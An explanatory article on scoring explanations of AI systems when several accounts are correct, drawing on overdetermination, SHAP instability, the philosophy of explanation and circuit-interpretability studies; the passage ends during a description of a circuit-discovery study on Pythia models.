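# Scoring AI explanations when several different accounts are all correct

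## What it means for several explanations of an AI system to be correct

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system produced a certain output or what one of its parts does. Researchers, auditors and regulators use explanations to find faults, justify decisions to the people affected and judge whether a system is safe. Because explanations can be wrong, they also score them by comparing each one with a human-written answer, asking a grader, or running a test on the system. All of these methods have trouble when one output has more than one correct explanation.

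Two explanations of the same decision can both be correct. Suppose a lending program refuses a loan if the applicant's income is below £20,000 or her debts exceed £10,000, and it checks both conditions every time. An applicant who earns £15,000 and owes £14,000 is refused. It is true that her income was too low and also that her debts were too high. Either condition would have been enough without the other, a situation known as overdetermination. A grader whose answer sheet lists only "low income" would mark the explanation about debt as wrong, although it is true.

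### What researchers try to explain

Most AI systems in current use are neural networks, which nobody can read the way anyone can read the lending program's two conditions. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights set during training, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, an article by the AI company Anthropic, explains that researchers know exactly what arithmetic every neuron does but do not know why these operations together produce the behaviour they see.

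The obvious first step is to describe neurons one at a time. If a neuron's activation is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, it may stand for blue. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have increasingly turned to directions for this reason, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A direction is a weighted mixture of many neurons' activations. The word "feature" covers any neuron or direction that researchers treat as one unit to describe. Researchers still use single neurons too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can represent a language model's computation as sparsely as learned directions do. A circuit is a larger unit, the part of a network that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour,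 drawn as a diagram of components and the information that flows between them.

Language models also write text that reads like an explanation. One kind is a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out step by step before its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats it as one form of explanation, alongside highlighted input words and reasons in ordinary prose. Another kind is a self-report, which is what a model states about its own internal processing or reasons. For example, a loan officer might ask a model why it recommended a refusal, and the model might reply that the income was too low. That reply might come from the state it describes, or it might be the sort of reason people usually give. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore counts a report as introspective only if, among other conditions,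 it is accurate and the internal state caused it by a route inside the model. Whether models have any privileged access to their own states is unsettled; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed.

### Five reasons why accounts differ

Two accounts sometimes differ because they answer different questions, and philosophers have developed theories of explanation about this. For example, a bank's program refuses an application from a woman who owes little and earns £18,000. If someone asks why it refused her but approved her brother, who owes the same, the answer is that he earns more than £20,000. If they ask why it refused her in March after approving her in January, the answer is that the bank raised the income limit in February. Both answers are correct, but a scorer using an answer sheet for one question would mark the answer to the other wrong.

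Accounts can also describe the same event at different levels of detail. For example, "Her income was too low" and "the comparison on line 12 came out true and set the output to 'refuse'" can describe the same refusal, with the second giving more detail about how the program produced it.

Two accounts of a larger system may cover different parts of it. Suppose the bank's software first reads the income from a scanned payslip and then applies the limits. A description of the scanning step and a description of the limits are both true but incomplete. Such partial accounts are common in work on neural networks. Barez and colleagues note that researchers may find a real causal pathway without finding the others, and then can't easily tell whether that pathway is sufficient or is one of several that jointly produce the behaviour.

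Correct accounts can also name different sufficient causes. In the case of the applicant with low income and high debts, either her income or her debts alone would have been enough for a refusal.

Finally, the available tests may be unable to distinguish between rival accounts. Suppose outsiders cannot inspect another bank's program. In the bank's files, all the low-income applicants, and no others, live in the Northgate district. One auditor concludes that the program tests only income, and another that it tests only the district. Each account predicts every decision on file, but they contradict each other, so at most one is true, and both may be false.

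### All correct, or all passing the test

Accounts can all be true together if they differ only in the question they answer, the level of detail they give, the part they describe or the sufficient cause they name, so it is wrong for a score to accept one and reject the rest. But it would also be wrong to accept both the income and district accounts as true just because both passed.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the formal reason why passing is not enough. Everything on record, o, has some distribution p(o), and a proposed explanation adds a rule q(z | o) that links the record to the hidden mechanism z. Summing their product, p(o)q(z | o), over every possible z returns p(o), whatever q is. Incompatible explanations can therefore fit the same record perfectly, and more observations of the same kind will never show which is right.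 A different kind of observation would help, such as a low-income applicant from outside Northgate.

Different search settings can produce different explanations of the same behaviour in a real network. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to pick the right name to complete a sentence about two people. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of search settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a usable result. About 48 per cent of these results placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers and about 44 per cent mainly in its late layers. Mahale calls these claims contradictory. Some of the conflict may be milder, because the settings include different measures of success and so the results may answer different questions. Circuit size also accounts for much of the conflict, but even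 among circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs differed on the layers. The study covers one model and one task.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that many incompatible explanations can also pass strict causal tests. It considers the pragmatic reply that uniqueness may not matter if the accounts let people predict or control the system. This is reasonable as long as the accounts agree about the cases at hand. The income and district accounts would serve a bank equally well in such cases, but they would lead to different answers if a regulator asked whether the bank discriminates by address.

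### One model, or many equally good ones

All of these accounts concern a single system. The Rashomon effect instead involves many models that perform a task equally well but work differently inside. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting versions of one crime. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks on each of three data tables and 20 larger ones on news texts, varying only the random starting values within each set. The networks they kept had nearly indistinguishable outputs, but their explanations often varied widely. The effect doesn't always occur: when Bensmail (2026) retrained networks in *EvoXplain*, the explanations fell into distinct groups on a table of incomes but formed a single group on a table of breast cancer cases.

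The distinction matters to anyone who keeps explanations on file. If a bank retrains its model and then obtains a new reason for an old refusal, that reason explains the retrained model and is not a second correct explanation of the original refusal.

Disagreement also arises when the model stays the same and the method of explanation changes. Most of this work concerns feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to the output. "Feature" here means a column of input data, such as income, not a neuron or a direction. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applied four attribution methods to one network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. One method ranked a score for family history first. Another, SHAP, ranked glucose first and counted body mass index as evidence against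 diabetes, while a third counted it as evidence for diabetes. Each method defines "contribution" differently, so the opposite signs for body mass index do not by themselves prove either method wrong.

### One refusal, two lists of reasons

SHAP deserves a closer look, because its reasons can change even when both the model and the method stay fixed. It estimates Shapley values, a device from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. An input's value is the average change in the model's output when that input joins each possible group of the others. With two inputs the calculation is short:

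income's share = ½ [v(income) − v(none)] + ½ [v(income and debt) − v(debt)]

Here v is the model's average output when the inputs in brackets keep the applicant's own values and the other inputs take values from other people in the "background" data. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. If the background consists of applicants whom the lending program would approve, then for the applicant with low income and high debts, income gets credit of ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½, and debt gets the same.

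However, the choice of background can decide the ranking. Suppose the program instead refuses only people who have both high debts and low incomes. If 60 per cent of the background applicants have high debts, 20 per cent have low incomes and the two are independent, income scores 0.64 and debt 0.24. Swapping the percentages swaps the scores, and each ranking is correct for its own comparison group.

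Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same trained model, each time with a new random sample of 100 background applicants. For applicant 187 in a German credit dataset, the model predicted a 0.94 probability of bad credit risk. In one run, the top three reasons were the size of the loan, existing credits and the loan's duration. In another, they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. No input was in the top three in more than three runs.

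Applicant 187 is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three inputs stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs. On a larger credit dataset, with the same type of model, pairs of runs disagreed about even the leading reason in 42.9 per cent of comparisons.

Both lists for applicant 187 are correct if each is read as relative to its own hundred background applicants, and in that sense it is fair for Hwang and colleagues to call such explanations "internally valid". But a bank would more likely read a list as the top three reasons relative to all its past applicants. There is only one correct top three for that comparison, so two lists with nothing in common cannot both be right. Some of the variation is clearly sampling error. On the larger dataset, the share of run pairs with different top threes fell from 49 to 19 per cent when the background grew from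 100 to 1,600 applicants. Agreement between runs does not show that their lists are correct, however. Summarising the background by cluster centres made the runs much more consistent, but for one model type the resulting top three differed from the full-data answer in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent for random samples.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and three ways to score

Researchers need to decide what a score should measure before choosing one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an account describes what the system did to reach its output, and plausibility is how convincing the account is to a person. An account can have either quality without the other, so a score that rewards plausibility may favour a convincing account over an accurate one.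 Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies the system and will therefore be inaccurate in some respect.

Faithfulness depends on the explanation target, the exact thing that an account is meant to explain. Suppose a programmer rewrites the lending program so that it checks income first and stops as soon as it finds a reason to refuse. It still makes the same decision for every possible applicant, but for the applicant with both problems it now stops before checking her debts. The account about debt is still true of the rule, but it is unfaithful to this run of the program. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which is not true of the two versions of this program.

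The simplest way to score an account is to compare it with one reference explanation, usually from a person. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human references to measure faithfulness, since people tend to write what the model should have done. Rawal and colleagues add that with a fixed reference for each case, the same account scores best for every model, including equally accurate models that work differently.

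A multiple-reference score compares the account with several references. If the answer sheet lists both "low income" and "high debts", an account that gives either one gets full marks when the grader counts the best match, but only half when the grader averages the comparisons, even though the account contains no error. A correct account missing from the answer sheet still fails under both methods.

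A reference-free score tests an account without comparing it to a reference answer, often by testing the system itself. Such tests can give different results for the same account. One test keeps only the factor that the account names and checks whether the decision stands. Low income alone leads to a refusal, and so do high debts alone, so both accounts pass. Another test removes the named factor and checks whether the decision changes. Raising the applicant's income to £30,000 doesn't change the refusal, and neither does clearing her debts instead, so both accounts fail even though both are true.

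Rawal and colleagues propose a reference-free score that finds the recorded cases most similar on the inputs an account names, then checks whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case in question. At the bank with the Northgate files, the income account and the district account would both score well, because income and district always go together in the files. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a related objection to scoring a description of a model's internal state by whether a second model can rebuild the state from it. The description can contain enough information to rebuild the state and still describe it wrongly.

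## One road accident, many causes: what philosophers say

Philosophers of science discussed events with several correct explanations long before anyone tried to explain a neural network. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), N. R. Hanson gave the well-known example of a death on the road. A physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brake blocks, and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Hanson concluded that there are "as many causes of x as there are explanations of x". Miller (2020), who presented the passage to AI researchers, added on a slide that none of the explanations is truer than the others, although the context of the question makes some more relevant.

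Suppose all four speakers have their facts right, and the crash required the shrubbery, the brake defect and the driver's negligence together. Then cutting the shrubs, mending the brakes and driving carefully would each have prevented it. The haemorrhage came later and is how the crash caused death, so all four accounts are compatible.

Removing any one of the three factors prevents the crash, so each account passes the removal test. Each account fails the test of keeping only one factor, because no single factor produces a crash on its own. These results are the opposite of those for the lending program, where low income and high debts were each enough for a refusal. A scorer who used only one of the tests would therefore reject true accounts in one of the two cases.

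### The three parts of a why-question

Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, uses Hanson's accident to argue that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same words can express many different questions. Van Fraassen's *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), an extract from the same book, gives the formal version. A why-question Q has three parts:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

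P is the topic, the fact someone wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which specifies the kind of reason wanted, such as a motive, a function or the events leading up to the fact. The answer "because A" claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A bears the relation R to P and X.

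One of van Fraassen's examples concerns paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in some of them. A mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers do not. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if everyone at his country club has also had untreated syphilis, the question of why he has paresis when the other members do not has no answer, even though its topic is the same.

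Hanson did not spell out his speakers' questions, but two of them could be these:

| | Town planner | Carriage-builder |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The carriage crashed at this turning and someone died | The same |
| Contrast class | The topic, and a fatal crash at each of the other turnings on the road | The topic, and the carriage stopping in time |
| Relevance relation | Features of the road that make a crash likelier | Features of the carriage that affect how quickly it stops |
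| Correct answer | Tall shrubbery hid the road at this turning only | The brake blocks had a defect |

Changing either the contrast class or the relevance relation can change the answer. If the planner asks why someone died rather than escaping with bruises, the relevant feature of the road might be a stone wall beside it. If the builder keeps the same contrast but asks how the driver behaved, the answer is the driver's negligence.

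Van Fraassen says that in a certain sense the planner's and the builder's answers cannot be combined. The planner considers a different road with the same carriage, the builder considers a different carriage with the same road, and nobody can do both at once. Both accounts can still be correct, since it can be true that clearing the shrubs would have prevented the crash despite the faulty brakes, and that sound brakes would have prevented it despite the shrubs.

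### Ranking the answers

All four accounts are acceptable on this theory if each answers its own speaker's question. Van Fraassen ranks only answers to the same question. He asks how probable the answer is given accepted background knowledge, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant.

The last check uses a relation called screening off. Suppose a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, and it refuses Janet. Being a woman seems to make her refusal more likely. But she applied to the history department, which refuses 80 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women. Once we know this, learning that she is a woman leaves the probability of refusal at 80 per cent. Her choice of department screens off her sex, so it is the better answer to why she was refused. Van Fraassen gives no formula for combining the three checks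 and says he is less confident about this part of his theory. The checks do not rank the planner's answer against the builder's.

People nevertheless talk about "the" cause of an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* notes that their choices look capricious until you know what they are investigating, and then become predictable. J. L. Mackie accounted for this with a "causal field", a background of conditions that a speaker takes for granted and so never names as the cause. If three human graders agree that the brakes are the best explanation, then, they may just have the same unstated contrast in mind.

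Some philosophers deny that context has so much influence. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) calls the view that context determines which relevance relation and contrast make an explanatory sentence true enticing but flawed. If context affects only what is helpful to say, a grader should mark the builder's reply to the planner as true but unhelpful, but if it also affects what is true, the reply may be a false answer to the planner's question.

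### Can almost anything explain almost anything?

In 1987 Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen's relevance relation, R, has no limits. Lloyd and Anderson set out the argument in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993). An answer is relevant if it bears R to the topic and contrast class, and the formal definition does not restrict R. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year, and lets R be astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then counts as a relevant answer. With a suitable choice of R, any truth could be the only explanation of any other truth.

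Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, reply that Kitcher and Salmon misread van Fraassen's theory. Van Fraassen writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Context determines only which factors matter among those that are relevant according to accepted science. Astral influence is not one of them, so the right response is to reject the question about Kennedy, as Kitcher and Salmon themselves recommend.

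This answers the objection to the book as a whole, but the formal definition is looser than the sentence Lloyd and Anderson rely on. When van Fraassen discusses why an electrical conductor warped, he allows even witches' spells to count as relevant at first and leaves dismissing them to the later evaluation.

The restriction also depends on what a community accepts. Lloyd and Anderson imagine Dick, who denies that smoking has anything to do with lung cancer. He may reject a question about a patient's smoking history if he justifiably holds a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant, but not if he relies on a tarot reader. A community with a well-supported but false theory could therefore accept wrong explanations and reject good questions. Salmon wanted a standard that would separate correct explanations from merely accepted ones.

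### One complete story or several

Salmon found such a standard in the work of Peter Railton, who proposed in 1981 that every ordinary explanation gives information about an "ideal explanatory text". This text would set out everything relevant to why the event happened, including the laws involved. Nobody writes such texts, but an ordinary statement is explanatory to the extent that it would help someone who has not seen the text to answer questions about it. For Hanson's accident, the text would cover the shrubbery, the brakes, the driver's conduct and the bleeding, and how each contributed to the death. Each speaker's interests determine which part of the text they pass on, but not what the text contains.

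In principle, this lets us rank accounts that answer different questions, because one account is more explanatory than another if it removes more uncertainty about the text. But Lloyd and Anderson report that Railton himself admits people will often be unable to say how much information an explanation carries, because they do not know the full text.

Van Fraassen rejects the idea that a complete explanation exists apart from anyone's question. He argues that an omniscient being would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but that this information would not be an explanation until the being took an interest in a particular contrast. Lloyd and Anderson think the dispute makes no difference to scientific practice. Scientists can consult only the theories they have, so both sides would reject the same questions, give the same answers and evaluate them the same way. Their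 argument is weaker for a neural network than for a road accident. Engineers can read every weight in a network and rerun every step, so for a very small network they could write something close to the ideal text and check partial accounts against it.

Pluralists doubt that one text would serve every purpose, even if somebody wrote it. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), argues that any event exhibits many causal patterns, and that which pattern explains it depends on the interests of the people asking. Adding detail can make an explanation worse by hiding that pattern. Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and C. Kenneth Waters, in *Scientific Pluralism* (2006), go further, arguing that some phenomena may need several approaches that nobody can merge, and that only investigating each case will show which ones do. Longino's main example is research on human behaviour,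 where geneticists and researchers who study family environment each measure some causes and treat the others as background.

Hanson's accident supports Potochnik's view better than it supports the claim that approaches cannot merge. Saying that the crash required the shrubbery, the defect and the negligence together combines three of the accounts, and it implies that the crash would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. But a planner deciding which hedges to cut across a county needs to know what crashes at blind turnings have in common, and the details of one brake block would distract from that.

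### Two causes, each enough

Overdetermination is harder for philosophers than Hanson's accident, because no single cause is necessary. On the simplest counterfactual theory, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Suppose Pam and Bob each throw a brick at a window. The bricks strike together, and either alone would have shattered the glass. Since the window would have shattered without Pam's throw, and also without Bob's, the theory implies that neither throw was a cause, even though the bricks broke the window.

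In other cases, too many events count as causes under the theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* points out that a president's death would not have happened if his grandmother had not given birth to his mother, yet nobody would call that birth the cause of his death.

David Lewis, who did most to develop counterfactual theories, set aside cases like the two bricks because he had no firm opinion about the right verdict. Another response is that only the two throws together caused the damage, since the window would have survived if neither had happened. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a third in 2005, which lets the tester change other facts first. If 1 means that something happened and 0 that it did not, the case is

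window = Pam or Bob

with both throws at 1. Changing Pam to 0 makes no difference while Bob stays at 1. But if the tester first sets Bob to 0, the window breaks when Pam throws and survives when she does not. Pam's throw therefore counts as a cause, and the same steps show that Bob's does too. The definition limits which facts the tester may change, so that irrelevant events do not qualify. Applied to the lending program, this test accepts both the income account and the debt account.

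The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that is easy to confuse with this one. Pam throws, and Bob, who was about to throw, holds back when he sees her. Again the window would have shattered without Pam's throw, because Bob would have thrown instead, but this time her throw was the only cause. Philosophers call this pre-emption. A common way to get the right verdict is to hold fixed that Bob did not throw, and then ask what would have happened if Pam had not thrown either.

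The rewritten lending program, which refused the applicant without checking her debts, is also a case of pre-emption. Removing one factor has the same effect on its decision as on the original program's, so a scorer has to look at the intermediate steps to tell the two programs apart.

### Rival accounts that fit the same evidence

In another of the encyclopedia's examples, the wizards Merlin and Morgana each cast a spell that has a 50 per cent chance of turning a prince into a frog at midnight. The spells work directly, with no intermediate events, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. The cause could have been Merlin's spell alone, Morgana's alone, or both. These three accounts contradict each other but fit the same laws and events. Some philosophers conclude that facts about causes do not reduce to anything else. Critics in the tradition of David Hume reply that nobody could know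 such facts.

Philosophers speak of underdetermination when the evidence fits several theories that contradict each other. New evidence can sometimes settle which theory is right, as a poor applicant from outside Northgate would for the two auditors, but in other cases no observation could. Newton believed that the centre of the solar system is at rest in absolute space. A rival theory in which the centre drifts through space at a constant speed predicts the same observable motions.

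When rival theories fit the same evidence, many people would choose the simpler one. Van Fraassen thinks simplicity is a good reason to use a theory but no sign that the theory is true. He finds it absurd to suppose that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated.

### Explanatory virtues as criteria

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take the opposite view in *Evaluating Explanations*, a paper on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks by finding the mechanisms inside them. They begin with two published explanations of networks trained on the same algorithmic task. Both explanations seemed valid, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a set of "explanatory virtues", which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth, as distinct from properties that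 researchers happen to like.

Some of the virtues concern fit with evidence. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation E gives to the data its author had, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that came later. Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well E connects separate observations. For two observations it is

log [ P(x₁, x₂ | E) ÷ ( P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) ) ]

Suppose two carriages crash at Hanson's turning in the same week. The planner blames the shrubbery, which is overgrown in half of all weeks and makes every carriage that passes in those weeks crash. Each crash then has a probability of ½, and the probability of both is also ½, which gives a co-explanation of log 2, or one bit. The builder blames the brakes, and says each carriage has an independent 50 per cent chance of a defect that makes it crash. The probability of both crashes is then ¼, and co-explanation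 is zero. The planner's account scores higher, but the first carriage may still have had defective brakes, so a score designed to choose between rival accounts can easily mislead when the accounts are compatible.

Simplicity is harder to pin down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider counting the entities that an explanation mentions, measuring the length of its description, and measuring the shortest program that would generate it. They acknowledge that different measures may rank the same explanations differently. They also use complexity to define an explanation that is "hard to vary", which means that no small edit would raise the score

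log P(data | E) − complexity of E

Suppose the auditor says that the bank with the Northgate files refuses everyone with a low income. Adding "except people called Zoe", when no Zoe is on file, makes the account more complex without changing its fit, so its score falls, which is a sensible penalty for padding. But the income and district accounts fit the files equally well and are about equally short, so the score cannot be used to decide between them. That decision has to rest on fruitfulness, which requires new data to assess.

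Van Fraassen would accept accuracy and fruitfulness, since he too wants theories to fit what people observe. The disagreement is about virtues such as simplicity. A simpler account is less likely to have been fitted to accidental patterns in the data, so there is good reason to expect it to predict better. But that reason doesn't help us choose between two accounts that would make the same predictions in every possible case.

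Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the virtues to four methods of explaining networks. They find one of these, compact proofs, promising. It turns an account of a network into a mathematical guarantee about the network's performance, and a better account allows a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. They say current methods often neglect simplicity and co-explanation.

### One network, many interpreters

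In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that there is something definite for these accounts to be right about. They define a network's "ur-explanation" as the idealised explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structures it learned, and argue that each network has only one. The ur-explanation is much like Railton's ideal text for a road accident. An account is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer match the network's own, so producing the same outputs is not enough.

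Their measure assesses faithfulness only at the level of the algorithm, one of three levels that David Marr distinguished. The other two are the goal that the algorithm achieves and its physical implementation. A correct statement of the network's goal predicts no intermediate activations, so it cannot earn credit on this measure.

Even when there is a single ur-explanation, several accounts can be good, because people differ in what they know and want. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard explanations as compressions that help someone understand, and in *Evaluating Explanations* they measure an account's length relative to a background theory. An interpreter who knows what a Fourier transform is can state in one line what another would need a page to say. Which of two accounts is shorter may therefore depend on the interpreter.

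In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) notes that practical considerations and the interests of the people involved determine how far down a mechanistic explanation goes. An engineer repairing a network may need to know about single neurons, while an auditor may only need to know about a much larger component.

### A false account stays false

A false account is false whatever the question, concepts or aims behind it. On van Fraassen's theory, "because A" is a correct answer only if A is true. If investigators find that the brake blocks were sound, the builder's account is wrong, and it would also be wrong as an answer to the planner or the barrister.

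Potochnik allows explanations to contain deliberate falsehoods, such as treating a road as perfectly flat. Such a simplification can leave the real causal pattern intact. But this does not justify the builder in blaming sound brakes, because that explanation describes a causal pattern that was not there.

An account can also name something real that played no part in the accident. Suppose the driver never touched the brake, though the brake blocks did have a dangerous defect. Carriage-builders ask about such defects, but this one did not cause the crash. An account of a neural network can fail in the same way, by naming a component that responds to the right words but has no effect on the output.

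## Circuits: from a small logic network to language models

Researchers can check whether a component affects a network's output by changing the component and rerunning the network. In a very small network, they can also test every possible account of how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, does this for networks that have learned simple logical rules. Its main example is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

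### Two formulas, one truth table

There is more than one way to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs, A and B. Formula 1 checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Formula 2 checks that either only A is 1 or only B is 1.

| A | B | A or B | Not both | Formula 1: (A or B) and not both | Only A | Only B | Formula 2: only A or only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
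| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas give the same output in every row, so we can't choose between them from outputs alone. But their intermediate columns differ, so someone who can look inside a network can check whether it holds a value for "A or B" or for "only A".

A complete account of such a network specifies which neurons and connections perform the computation and what those neurons represent. Researchers can start with either part.

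### From a circuit to its meaning

Suppose a researcher starts by looking for a circuit. She picks some neurons and connections, deletes everything else and runs what is left. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the remainder and the full network give different outputs:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which they agree ÷ all inputs)

A circuit that reproduces three of the four rows has an error of 0.25, and a perfect circuit has an error of zero.

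She then interprets each neuron in the circuit by choosing a cut-off, so that activations above it count as 1 and those below it count as 0. This mapping is consistent if, whenever she runs the network, each neuron's 1 or 0 matches the result of applying the logical rule she has assigned to it, such as "and" or "or", to the 1s and 0s of the neurons that feed into it.

The same neuron can have more than one consistent reading. In a network that Méloux and colleagues list in detail, one neuron has its lowest activation when both inputs are 1, a higher one when both are 0, and its highest when exactly one is 1. With a cut-off of 0.78 the neuron stands for "not both", and with a cut-off of 0.99 it stands for "exactly one". Both descriptions of its activity are true, and they conflict only if each is meant to name the distinction that the next layer uses.

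### From a formula to the neurons

The other strategy starts with a formula and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. The test is to transplant a value from one run into another. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold "A or B". She then runs it on a second input, the base, but overwrites those neurons with the recorded activations. Finally, she makes the same substitution in the formula and compares the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which they match:

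interchange intervention accuracy = matching pairs ÷ all pairs

Four possible inputs give 16 pairs of base and source. Suppose the base is A = 1, B = 0 and the source is A = 1, B = 1. The value of "A or B" is 1 in both, so formula 1 predicts the transplant will leave the output at 1. The value of "only A" is 1 in the base and 0 in the source, so formula 2 predicts the output will drop to 0. One group of neurons therefore can't score perfectly both as "A or B" and as "only A". This makes the test much stricter than comparing outputs, although both formulas can still pass if they use different neurons.

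### Thousands of accounts of six neurons

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. They found 85 circuits with zero error. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for 45,543 accounts in total. When they started from formulas instead, they tried only two and found 159 perfect mappings, with at least one for each.

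They call most of these accounts incompatible, by which they mean that two accounts give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This definition is broader than contradiction. For example, two of the formulas that passed in the network they list in detail are

not (A and B), and (A or B)

not [(A and B) or not (A or B)]

Both can be placed on the same two neurons with the labels 1 and 0 swapped on each, so they describe one computation in different notation. Similarly, the first four of the 24 interpretations listed for one circuit have identical cut-offs, and their rules for the neurons differ only on combinations of values that no input produces. Two accounts that locate "A or B" in different neurons can also both be true if the network has a copy in each.

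Other accounts on the list do contradict each other. In one, the output neuron reverses the value of one neuron in the layer below and ignores its neighbour. In another, it copies the neighbour and ignores the first neuron. Both are consistent with every input, so both pass. Changing one of the two neurons while holding the other fixed would help decide between them.

The number of accounts grows quickly with network size. For the strategy that starts from circuits, the median rose from 38 accounts with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. For the strategy that starts from formulas, it rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

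Training a network on several tasks has the opposite effect. When networks with three neurons per hidden layer had to compute up to four logical rules at once, the number of accounts for each rule fell, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. Adding a fifth and sixth rule made no clear difference. Language models perform many tasks at once, so the effect may help there too, but these networks are far too small to show how much.

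Choosing the simplest account does not solve the problem either. Formula 1 needs one fewer logical operation than formula 2, but that is not evidence that a trained network uses it. If one formula fits two different sets of neurons, both accounts are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

### A perfect score for a rule the model doesn't follow

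In a language model, an intermediate value rarely sits in one neuron, so researchers search for a transformation of the activations that isolates it. The freedom to choose this transformation weakens the test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a suitable transformation always exists if transformations can be arbitrarily complicated, and shows that researchers can find one in practice even for networks that cannot do the task.

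Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this can happen even when the search is restricted to simple transformations, a restriction that was supposed to prevent it. They imagine a model that correctly writes "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". They add a neuron that is +1 when the subject of the sentence is feminine and −1 when it is masculine, and give it no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose a researcher takes the direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, and transplants the value along it from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. The difference of 2 on the gender neuron becomes a shift of 1 on each of the two original directions, and the shift on the verb direction can change "is" to "are". The test would then wrongly indicate that the model makes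 verbs plural after feminine subjects.

Sutter and colleagues found such features in language models, for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the transplant test is necessary but not sufficient for an account to be faithful.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers use programs that search for one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual procedure averages the importance of each connection over all the examples of a task and returns a single circuit. If the model handles some examples differently from others, the procedure cannot show this. To learn whether there are several circuits, researchers have to run the search several times and compare the results.

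In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task they used, each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. Four versions of the task used words from different frequency bands, from rare to very common, and a fifth mixed the bands. The researchers ran the search three times for each version and model, with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

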